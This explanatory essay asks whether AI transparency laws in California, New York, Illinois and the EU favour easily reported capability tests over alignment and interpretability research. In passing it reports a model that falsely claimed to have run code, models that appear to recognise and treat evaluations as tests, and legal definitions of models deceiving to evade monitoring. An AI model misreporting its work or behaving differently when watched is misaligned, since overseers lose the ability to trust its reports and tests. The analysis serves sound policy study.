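# Do AI transparency laws favor safety methods that are easy to report?

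## The argument, the laws and the kinds of safety work

AI transparency laws require developers of the most advanced AI models to document how they test for severe risks and what they do about those risks. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union each have such a law. One argument is that these laws favor safety work that is easy to write up. Suppose a company spends a month testing whether its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and a year studying why models sometimes pick up unintended goals. The testing produces a score, which the company can publish next to the score at which it has promised to add safeguards. The research might lead to a better way of training models or to a dead end, but either way it produces no figure for the model the company is about to release.

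Legibility bias is the hypothesized tendency of disclosure requirements to reward safety work that outsiders can easily read and compare, whatever its value for safety. The argument is that if the law requires documents, companies will fund more testing and less research. But a company might equally run the tests, publish the results and continue its research as before.

### Kinds of safety work and the documents that report them

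A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for example whether it can help to build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Developers compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they say they will add safeguards or hold back a model. These tests affect decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. So some easily reported work is also useful, and critics of the laws have to allow for that.

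A model's propensity is what it tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. A model may be able to deceive its users but hardly ever do it. Alignment research tries to make models pursue the goals and values their developers intend, so it bears mostly on propensity. An interpretability audit examines a model's internal activity (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) for signs of hidden goals, deception or other unsafe traits. Unlike much alignment research, an audit concerns one particular model and can produce a finding about it, though the finding usually takes more explaining than a score does.

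A method is reportable to the extent that its result fits into a public document as a short, checkable statement about a particular model. Reportability varies within the kinds of work just described. Alignment research can produce a percentage, such as how often a model lies in a set of staged situations, while a capability evaluation can end in pages of qualifications. The weapons test and the year of research are clear cases, but plenty of safety work falls between them.

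Companies report their results in several kinds of document. A frontier AI framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risk across its frontier models. A transparency report comes out with each new model. A system card is a developer's own report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards at release. Companies were writing system cards before any law required them to. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets a system card serve as the transparency report, as do the laws in California and New York. Two other kinds of document give developers more room to make an argument. A risk report gathers the evidence for and against serious risk from a developer's models, including gaps and incidents. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use.

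### The disclosure laws in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists four main obligations. Large developers must publish a framework. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a model, must report critical safety incidents to the state, and must not punish whistleblowers. The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would also have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. SB 53 mostly requires developers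 to write things down, so it matters a good deal which safety methods are easy to document.

The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model might do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control.

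New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026. The legal publisher Mondaq (2026) notes that the act's framework requirement uses the same language as California's. A new state office will oversee the law, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a research center at Binghamton University will help the office review the frameworks companies submit. The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

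Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as using the same core template. Most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework and the duty to hire an independent auditor every year start on 1 January 2028 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The auditor checks compliance with the law, and no other state requires such an audit.

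The European Union's AI Act goes further, placing duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can serve many different uses. Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties and must address risks of large-scale harm, including weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Some of the documentation goes only to authorities or to companies that build on the model, and need not be made public. Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Most leading developers in Europe and the United States have signed it, but Meta has refused, according to *EU blir världens AI-polis* from the Swedish outlet Dagens PS.

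Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents from these providers, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set, which asked about model safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Dagens PS cites a researcher's estimate that about 35 people supervise the most powerful models, and puts the likely need at more than 150. An office that short of staff has a reason to prefer documents it can review quickly, though this is a guess about its incentives, not evidence of how it has judged any provider.

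No federal statute in the United States overrides the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that neither is a statute. When Wilson Sonsini compared the three state laws, also in July 2026, the federal government had not challenged California's or New York's.

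Congress could change this. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what SB 53 covers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, is now reworking it to override only state laws that are less strict than the bill. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation as of 2 December.

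### Where the idea of legibility comes from

The political scientist James C. Scott made "legibility" a term of art in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott argued that officials have trouble governing what they cannot count, so they simplify it until they can, and the simplification then changes the thing itself. The book's best-known case is forestry in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Foresters who cared mainly about revenue drew up tables to estimate how much timber a forest would yield. The tables left out fodder, medicinal plants, game and nearly everything else that villagers took from the woods. The foresters then began to plant forests that matched the tables, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. The first crop did very well, but later ones did worse, partly because the new forests lacked the undergrowth and mix of species that had kept the soil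 healthy.

Another of Scott's examples, a French tax on houses based on their number of doors and windows, is closer to the situation of an AI company. Officials could count these from outside, and bigger houses generally had more of them, so the count was a fair measure of size. Because people knew what officials would count, they built houses with as few openings as they could, and Scott blames the tax for long-lasting damage to the health of the rural population. If a disclosure law distorts safety research, it presumably also does so through the choices of those it regulates, since no agency in Sacramento or Brussels assigns researchers to projects.

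Scott did not think legibility was bad in itself, because a government that doesn't understand a society can't do much to help it. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because the Prussian foresters imposed their own categories, while SB 53 largely lets companies choose theirs. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), says that under the law, developers are trusted to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can then verify their claims. If the resulting documents rely heavily on capability tests, that may reflect habits the companies already had.

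### Four links that can each fail

The argument for legibility bias is a chain of four claims:

1. **The laws ask for some methods more than others.** A duty to describe "safety work" in general would not favor anything in particular. The state laws are more specific than that (they mention thresholds for dangerous capabilities, for instance), but a requirement can name one method and still leave plenty of room for others.

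2. **The methods that the laws ask for are easier to report.** This looks obvious for a test with a score. It is less obvious once the developer has to explain what the score means. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have more often been able to tell a test from real use, so that a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. An honest report of a capability evaluation then has to deal with that possibility, and it gets longer and harder to check.

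3. **Reporting them brings a reward.** Fines alone are a weak candidate. The most that Illinois or New York can charge for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer, and later violations can cost up to $3 million. A bigger reward would have to come from customers, investors, regulators or the press, and it depends on those people reading the documents and thinking better of a company that reports more tests. If they only check that a document exists, a company gains little by adding to it.

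4. **The reward moves investment away from everything else.** For this to happen, the two kinds of work have to compete for the same people, computing power or management attention. Economists have studied what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, and the answer depends on whether effort on one task makes the others more costly. A company with money to spare can hire more testers and leave its alignment team alone. It could even go the other way, if a worrying test result persuades managers to pay for research into its cause.

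A chain of claims like this is weaker than it seems when read straight through. If someone finds each claim 80% likely, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The figures are invented, and in practice each claim can be partly true, so the calculation is only a rough illustration. But it shows why a good case for one or two of the claims, which is fairly easy to make, doesn't establish the conclusion.

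The conclusion could also be true for reasons unrelated to the law. A company might shift staff from alignment research to testing because its customers want test results, or because its models have become capable enough to need more testing.

### What companies publish and what they fund

People who worry about legibility bias are often worried about two separate things, a bias in what companies publish and a bias in what they fund. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, of whom 30 run capability evaluations and 70 work on alignment and interpretability. After a disclosure law takes effect, it publishes a 200-page system card, with 180 pages about the evaluations. Anyone who judged the company's safety work by that document would greatly overestimate the share devoted to evaluations. But if the same 70 people are still doing the same research, the law has not shifted funding away from it.

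Now suppose the company hires 15 more people to run evaluations. Nobody has left the other safety work, although the evaluators' share of the staff rises from 30% to about 39%, which might look like a bias in funding. If the company instead fills those 15 positions by moving people from alignment and interpretability, leaving 55 there, the law has caused displacement, meaning a fall in unreported safety work that results from a rise in reported safety work. Displacement is harder to detect if the company had planned to expand its research team from 70 to 90 but kept it at 70 because of the law, since its staff lists would show no fall.

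A bias in publication can do harm even when funding does not change. Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. If that evidence comes mostly from capability tests, lawmakers may come to think that testing is most of safety work and write the next law accordingly. The bias in publication would then slowly lead to a bias in funding, which a comparison of budgets just before and after the first law would miss.

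Choosing a starting point is another problem for such a comparison. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, before SB 53 took effect and while most work of this kind was voluntary. A company that was already expanding its evaluation team to meet its own promises might have continued without any law.

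## Which safety methods the disclosure laws name

The claim that the laws call for some safety methods more than others is the easiest of the four to check, because the laws are public. The three state laws share most of their wording, so this section describes California's first and then how New York's and Illinois's differ. It covers the European rules separately because most of the detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice.

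### California's ten subjects

Section 22757.12 of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets out the bill's disclosure duties. Subdivision (a) lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover. Under item (2), the developer must describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Under item (3), it must describe how it applies mitigations "based on the results of assessments" under item (2), so it has to describe its safeguards as a response to its capability thresholds.

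The section doesn't provide as clearly for any other way of studying a model, and it never mentions alignment, interpretability or propensity. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model could carry out a serious cyberattack, while its alignment team has good evidence that the model would almost never try. The test results belong under item (2), but no item clearly covers the team's evidence. The developer could describe the training that made an attempt so unlikely as a mitigation under item (3). The law doesn't forbid this, but the developer has to work it out for itself.

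Still, item (2) specifies what developers should look for but not how. It sets no level of ability, lists no tests and does not require a score. A developer could state a threshold in words and use an interpretability audit to help decide whether a model has crossed it, for example by looking for signs that the model was holding back during a test. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the bill as prescribing no particular standards for what developers write.

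Other clauses can also cover work that is hard to report. Item (10) covers catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms. Whether a model will try to do this depends on its propensities, so a developer with relevant alignment or interpretability results could describe here how it uses them. The law's definition of catastrophic risk supports a broad reading because it includes models that escape their developer's control.

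Clause (c)(2)(D) requires the transparency report to summarize "other steps taken" to fulfill the framework for the model in question. If a company commits in its framework to an interpretability audit before each release, it has to summarize the audit in the report, but a company whose framework leaves audits out can carry one out without mentioning it there.

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and a violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, so companies have a reason to be careful about what they promise. A company can be fairly sure of finishing a set of questions about weapons before every launch, but much less sure that its interpretability team will reach a usable result in the same few weeks. The cautious course is to put the questions in the framework and keep the interpretability audit as a voluntary extra. It is unknown whether any company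 has reasoned this way.

Clause (c)(4) encourages, but does not require, developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. Item (1) requires the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Interpretability audits could qualify as best practices once researchers agree on how to do them, but until then this requirement favors methods that are already established.

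The remaining items cover the review of assessments before a model is released or used extensively inside the company, the use of outside assessors, updates to the framework, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the response to safety incidents, and internal governance. These items have little to do with scores, and most concern how the company is run. If SB 53 does draw people away from alignment research, some of them may end up in security or compliance instead of capability evaluation. The usual argument, which contrasts testing with research, leaves out this possibility.

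SB 53 comes closest to requiring a report on propensity in its rules on critical safety incidents. One such incident occurs when a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. The clause does not require developers to look for such incidents, so a company with excellent methods for detecting deception would have more to report than a company with none.

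### How capability thresholds entered the bill

Capability thresholds were a late addition to SB 53. The version from 8 July 2025 required developers to describe their testing procedures, including tests for misuse, malfunctions and models that evade control. They also had to describe their mitigations, how they judged whether these worked, and how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. The committee's July analysis set out amendments that added the thresholds, and the bill's author agreed to them.

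The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that a bill about testing procedures and mitigations might not reveal enough about what models could do. It cited two examples from a report by experts the governor had convened. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosed that the model had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks and that revisions in the next few months might reach the critical level. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini disclosed that some biology tests indicated that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Readers could learn from these disclosures how close a model was to a danger level the company had set, which they could not have learned from a description of its testing procedures.

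The committee gave several reasons for putting thresholds into the law. Developers already used them everywhere. Thresholds show how a developer gauges risk, which risks it considers most pressing, and when a model needs mitigations. Outside experts can also test a model against the same thresholds to check the developer's report, and the committee thought this reproducibility would build public trust.

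The point about outside experts is good evidence for the first link. A legislative committee preferred a type of disclosure partly because outsiders could check it, which is how legibility bias is supposed to begin. But the committee was comparing thresholds with descriptions of testing procedures, not with alignment research. Its first reason also counts against the idea that the law created the preference, because if thresholds were already widespread, the amendment mostly wrote an existing practice into the statute.

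The committee was probably too optimistic about how easily outsiders can check a threshold. Google's critical level, for example, applied to a model that could significantly assist with high-impact cyberattacks, cutting the resources they take by a factor of ten or more. An outside expert can give a model a set of hacking tasks, but it takes a lot more judgment to say whether the results amount to a tenfold saving for a real attacker.

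The July amendments went well beyond thresholds. Developers would have had to publish the results of their threshold tests and the results of any mitigations, explain the reasoning behind their conclusions, and tell the attorney general when a model first crossed certain thresholds. Yearly outside audits would have started in 2030. By September much of this had gone. In a second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, the committee listed what the legislature had cut to meet the objections of the bill's opponents:

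- The audits were gone.
- The maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million.
- Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risk from internal use, and would send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services instead.

Capability thresholds stayed in the bill.

SB 53's tilt toward easily reported methods comes partly from what legislators removed, and some of those removals matter more for this argument than the addition of thresholds. The 8 July version required a developer that released a model posing a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons for going ahead and any limitations in the assessments it had relied on. The disclosure section of the California Legislature's final text has no such clause and requires summaries of the assessments and their results. To explain why it thinks a dangerous model is safe to release, a developer would naturally include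 evidence about how the model tends to behave or what an examination of its internals found, but it can summarize its assessments by listing the tests and how the model did on them.

The change to internal-use assessments has a similar effect. Item (10), which mentions models circumventing oversight, is the part of the law that best fits alignment and interpretability work. A company must publish how it approaches that risk, but it sends the periodic summaries of what it found only to the state. Excellent work on the problem might impress state officials, but customers, investors and reporters would not see the summaries.

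### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that later amendments addressed this by aligning the act with California's. The text of those amendments, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the same ten subjects as California's act in the same order, including thresholds, mitigations based on them, the circumvention of oversight and "other steps taken".

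The differences between the New York and California laws are small, and they don't all point the same way. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how the developer approaches it. A company could supply the extra detail as more test results or as a fuller account of its research. New York also leaves out the clause that encourages developers to disclose more than the minimum, but this matters little because the clause isn't binding.

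The new state office's powers could matter more. The office can write rules to implement the act, and it may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples are information gathered after a safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and the delivery of frameworks to the office. Other requirements are possible, so the office could conceivably ask developers how they look for hidden goals. It could also issue a standard form with a column for scores, which would further favor methods that are easy to report. Starting in 2028, it must recommend any changes to the act in a yearly report to the governor and legislature.

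In the findings at the start of its law, California's legislature called for reporting that is "mandatory, standardized, and objective", and New York's legislature used the same adjectives for disclosures in its own findings. A table of test results fits that description more easily than a researcher's argument about why a model behaves as it does, so the wording hints at what the legislatures would prefer. Findings create no duties for developers, but officials may consult them when a provision is unclear.

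The Illinois General Assembly copied California's ten subjects, its clause on other steps and its clause encouraging fuller disclosure. It also required the summaries in a transparency report to be in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The act's definitions do not cover the term "machine-readable". If an ordinary text file is enough, the requirement favors no method. If officials come to expect structured data, a developer can enter a score and a threshold into separate fields but will struggle to do this with an explanation of how a model acquired a goal.

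In Illinois, the yearly audit must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and disclosure rules, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. An auditor who finds that a developer ran every test in its framework can report compliance even if the tests were badly chosen, which makes promises that are easy to check more attractive. But the auditor also sees unredacted material and must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. If a developer did promise interpretability audits, someone with relevant expertise could confirm that it had carried them out. In the other states, readers would mostly have to rely on the developer's own account.

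### What the European code requires

The detailed European rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues. The chapter goes further than the state laws by requiring measurable capability thresholds, and covers misalignment in far more depth.

The capability requirement is in Measure 4.1. Companies that sign the Code must set measurable risk tiers, the Code's version of thresholds, for each large-scale risk they identify. They must define the tiers by what a model can do, and at least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached. They may also use propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics in defining the tiers.

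A company that thinks tiers are unsuitable for a risk can use other criteria, unless the risk is one of four that the Code specifies: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Tiers based on capabilities fit the weapons case well, because a model with no useful knowledge of pathogens can't help anyone build a biological weapon. They fit loss of control less well. The Code's description of that risk mentions misalignment, deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and power-seeking, which are largely matters of what a model tends to do.

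The rule in Measure 4.1 is defensible for models that can't evade oversight. Such a model poses little threat to human control, however bad its tendencies, so a capability test can rule out the danger without anyone having to work out the model's goals. Once a model can evade oversight, evidence about its propensity to do so becomes essential, because a capability tier doesn't measure that. Under Measure 4.1, this evidence is still an optional part of a tier.

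Under another provision, benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test tasks) can help exempt a company from some duties, such as publishing a summary of its report on a new model. The company must show that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise, and know of no difference in the model's capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably add materially to the risk. It therefore has to run the benchmarks, but for propensities it only has to be unaware of any such difference. A company that studies propensities closely is more likely to find one and lose the exemption.

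Measure 3.2, on model evaluation, is much more open. It requires companies to use methods that are at least state of the art to study a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" (affordances are what its setting lets it do, such as which tools it can use). It also requires open-ended testing to look for unexpected behavior. The results of this testing are difficult to reduce to a score because the testers don't know in advance what they will find.

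The measure's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. They also include "model organisms", a technique from alignment research in which researchers deliberately give a model a flaw so that they can study it. Interpretability is not on the list, but since the list is only of examples, the text allows a company to add an interpretability audit to its evaluations.

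Other parts of the Code of Practice also prompt companies to think about alignment. Appendix 1.3.2 lists tendencies that companies should consider as sources of risk, starting with misalignment with human intent and including power-seeking and collusion between models. Another part of the appendix adds a lack of explainability or transparency. Possible safeguards under Measure 5.1 include filtering training data that might produce undesirable tendencies and finding ways to make chain-of-thought reasoning transparent. (A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.) Under the Code, companies should also tell the AI Office about developments that change the overall risk, such as a model's chain of thought becoming harder for people to read.

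The glossary's suggestions for showing that an evaluation's results are sound include using reasoning traces that evaluators can read and that reflect the model's inner workings, and measuring or reducing the model's ability to evade oversight. Both methods require research before evaluators can use them. A company may therefore need this research for its capability scores to stand up to scrutiny. The argument for legibility bias, which is that testing crowds out such research, tends to leave out this connection.

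Evaluations require the most documentation. In the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, a company must give all evaluation results relevant to the risks, explain how it ran and scored each evaluation, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one. It must also describe the model's propensities and the principles it intends the model to follow, but in much less detail. These requirements may both help and hurt evaluations, since they give outsiders a fuller picture but add to the staff time each test takes.

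The Code's preamble also recognizes innovation, stating that if a company can demonstrate equal or better safety by more efficient means, those means merit consideration for wider use. A strong new interpretability method could eventually benefit from this. But the company would first have to demonstrate that level of safety, which is hard to do with a method whose reliability is still in doubt.

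### How far the texts are tilted

The table compares how the laws treat several kinds of safety work. The three state laws share a column because their clauses on these points are almost identical. For the states, "required by name" means that a developer has to describe its approach to the subject but can choose its own method. "General clause" means that a developer could report the work under broader wording but could also leave it out.

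| Kind of work | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing capabilities against thresholds | Required by name | Required by name, with measurable tiers |
| Tests of propensity | General clause | Named, but optional in evaluations and tiers |
| Open-ended testing | General clause | Required by name |
| Changing a model's behavior through training | General clause | Named as an example |
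| Making chain-of-thought reasoning transparent | General clause | Named as an example |
| Interpretability audits | General clause | General clause |
| Alignment research not tied to a particular model | Absent | Absent, apart from safeguards planned for future models |
| Assessment by outsiders | Required by name | Required by name, with exceptions |
| Security of model weights | Required by name | Required by name, with exceptions |

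Comparing two hypothetical companies is a simple way to measure how much the laws favor some safety methods over others. Both have good security, governance and incident procedures, but one studies only what its models can do, while the other does only alignment and interpretability work and has no capability thresholds.

The first company could probably comply in the three states by setting thresholds, testing its models against them and publishing the results. For the clause on circumventing oversight, it could test whether its models can escape monitoring, which is another capability evaluation. The second company could not comply, however good its research was, because it would have nothing to write under item (2). In Europe, both would fall short of the Code. The second would have no capability tiers, and the first would have trouble describing its model's propensities, as the Code requires.

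So the first link holds, but in a fairly weak form. All four texts require capability work in some way, and none requires interpretability work. The bias is clearest for the year of research in the opening example, which concerned no particular model and has no place in a California transparency report. But the company gets no credit under the law for stopping that research. A company that already does both kinds of work can comply with all four texts without cutting either, so any pressure to cut back would have to come from the resources that reporting takes or from how people respond to the reports.

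## What makes a safety method easy or hard to report

The next claim in the argument is that the methods the laws call for are also easier to report. At least six properties help make a result reportable. Capability evaluations tend to have more of these properties than other safety work does, but fewer than people often assume.

### Six properties that help

Most obviously, a safety method is easier to report if its result is a number with a unit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. A number fits in a table, and readers can compare it across models. But people can still disagree about the thing it measures. The AI company Anthropic asked experts to rate, from 0 to 4, how much its model Claude Mythos 5.1 would help someone develop a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that two of the chemistry experts thought it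 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0.

Readers also need a threshold to tell whether a number is cause for concern, and many companies lack a usable one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The companies' thresholds often relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition.

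A safety method is easier to report if its results are about one model and are ready in time for that model's transparency report. Much research doesn't meet these conditions. The timing can also be difficult for slow capability tests such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Anthropic reserves the right to skip these trials for models that don't advance the frontier, when it expects the results won't change its risk assessment.

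Outsiders can check a result more easily if they can repeat the procedure, but developers sometimes have a good reason to withhold what they would need. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the model it released in June, describes a task in which a model studies measurements of RNA sequences and then designs better ones. The sequences are unpublished, so Anthropic can be fairly sure that its models didn't see the answers in training. This makes the score more reliable, but readers can't repeat the test and have to trust Anthropic and its partner, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, to report the score accurately.

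A lay reader should be able to understand the result. One of the two scores on the RNA task is a Spearman correlation, which measures how well the model's ranking of the sequences matches the true ranking. Few members of the public could interpret that score, but most could understand that Mythos 5 beat the 90th-percentile score among the people who had tried the same task.

Finally, a safety method is easier to report if publishing it doesn't give away a secret. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that details of a company's safeguards could help attackers or misaligned models get around them, and that details of how a company works could help its competitors. The paper mentions a researcher at the evaluation group METR who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security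 systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This was useful safety work, but a full public account of it would help future attackers. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties, though the public can't check a summary very well.

### A virology test, from questions to verdict

The Virology Capabilities Test comes close to having all six properties. It is a set of multiple-choice virology questions that include images, and Anthropic uses it to help judge whether a model could assist with known biological weapons. Human experts averaged 0.221, and Anthropic treats any score at or above that as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, so anyone can see that it beat the experts by a lot.

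Getting from a score to a verdict takes more judgment. The experts' average is a threshold only for this one test. The capability threshold in Anthropic's framework is whether a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential, and no score on a multiple-choice test settles that. Although Mythos 5.1 scored more than two and a half times the experts' average, Anthropic concludes only that the results support the view that the model "may cross" the threshold. It acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident either way, and applies the safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold.

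The score also depends on the version of the test, which Anthropic had recently updated to suit newer models. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, so their order reversed although neither model had changed. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, which seems right when every score is so far above 0.221. But a reader who compared one model's old score with the other's new score could easily mistake the change in the test for progress or decline.

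Other tests in the same group have similar problems. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 in June, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic counts as notable, although an earlier model had scored 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earn credit under the scoring guide, and did not believe the model had become less capable. A regulator who checked only whether the score reached 0.80 would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

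Another test asks whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening systems of companies that make custom DNA. The test has a count, a set of criteria and two stated levels of concern, but Anthropic plans to stop using it because it increasingly doubts that the results indicate whether the designs would work biologically. The levels of concern have also changed. In June, a model reached "high concern" if it evaded every screening method for at least one pathogen, while in September it had to meet all the criteria for all ten pathogens on all the methods.

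Some capability evaluations are as hard to report as any alignment research. In June, Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5 could replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of biological weapons, and judged the model to be borderline. The strongest single piece of evidence that it could came from a defensive exercise in which small teams used the model to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams that included specialists. The teams produced their plans in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

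Anthropic weighed this against the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment, and decided that the model fell short of the threshold. It also gave less weight to impressive test scores, reasoning that AI systems tend to do worse in real settings than on well-specified tasks. The company published many numbers about biology, but this decision depended largely on qualities that have no unit of measurement.

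### What an audit of a model's internals can claim

Anthropic also examined the inside of Mythos 5.1 with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes in ordinary English the numbers inside a model at one point in a text. A second AI system, built on Claude, used this tool while reading transcripts to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what the model had written or went beyond what its behavior showed. Claude then sorted the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them.

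Interpretability findings can be very easy to understand, so interpretability work doesn't always do worse on every property. In one coding session, the model wrote two strategies for a computer opponent in a game and told the user that the second won decisively "in my runs". It couldn't run code in that session, and the descriptions of its internal state at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". A lay reader will probably get more from this example than from a score of 0.58 on a virology test.

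In another case, a simulated user had become heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model behaved well, declining to make the user's major decisions and suggesting a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the tool's descriptions suggested the model was treating the exchange as a graded exercise.

These findings support claims about particular transcripts but not an estimate of how often the model does such things, because Anthropic applied the tool to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Most of the transcripts and all the internal readings came from an early version of the model, so the findings might not hold for the version that customers use. The tool's descriptions could also be mistaken. There was an independent check in the coding session, because the model had no means to run code and so can't have run anything, but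 there is none for the belief about grading.

Anthropic concluded that the patterns were consistent with earlier models and that none indicated significant misalignment concerns. It had no equivalent of the experts' 0.221 to show how bad a pattern would have to be to count as significant, so outsiders can do little to test that judgment.

Two months later, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave a percentage for one such pattern. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model was internally treating the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings tied this belief to a concrete choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

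The audit now had a unit, a number and earlier models for comparison. The number made the audit easier to report but not much easier to interpret. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the belief's effect on the model's behavior. The 43% could mean that the model behaved a little more carefully or that it hid something serious, and these would call for very different responses.

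### Training research that has no score of its own

The year of research in the opening example is even harder to report, though it may improve every model the company trains afterwards. Such research could improve safety more than a test, which can reveal a problem but can't fix it.

Anthropic devotes one sentence to this kind of work in its description of how it trained Mythos 5.1. The model went through "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" to align its behavior with the values in Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how it wants its models to behave. The matching sentence in the June card has "substantial" instead of "rigorous". Readers can't tell from either sentence what, if anything, the company changed between the two models.

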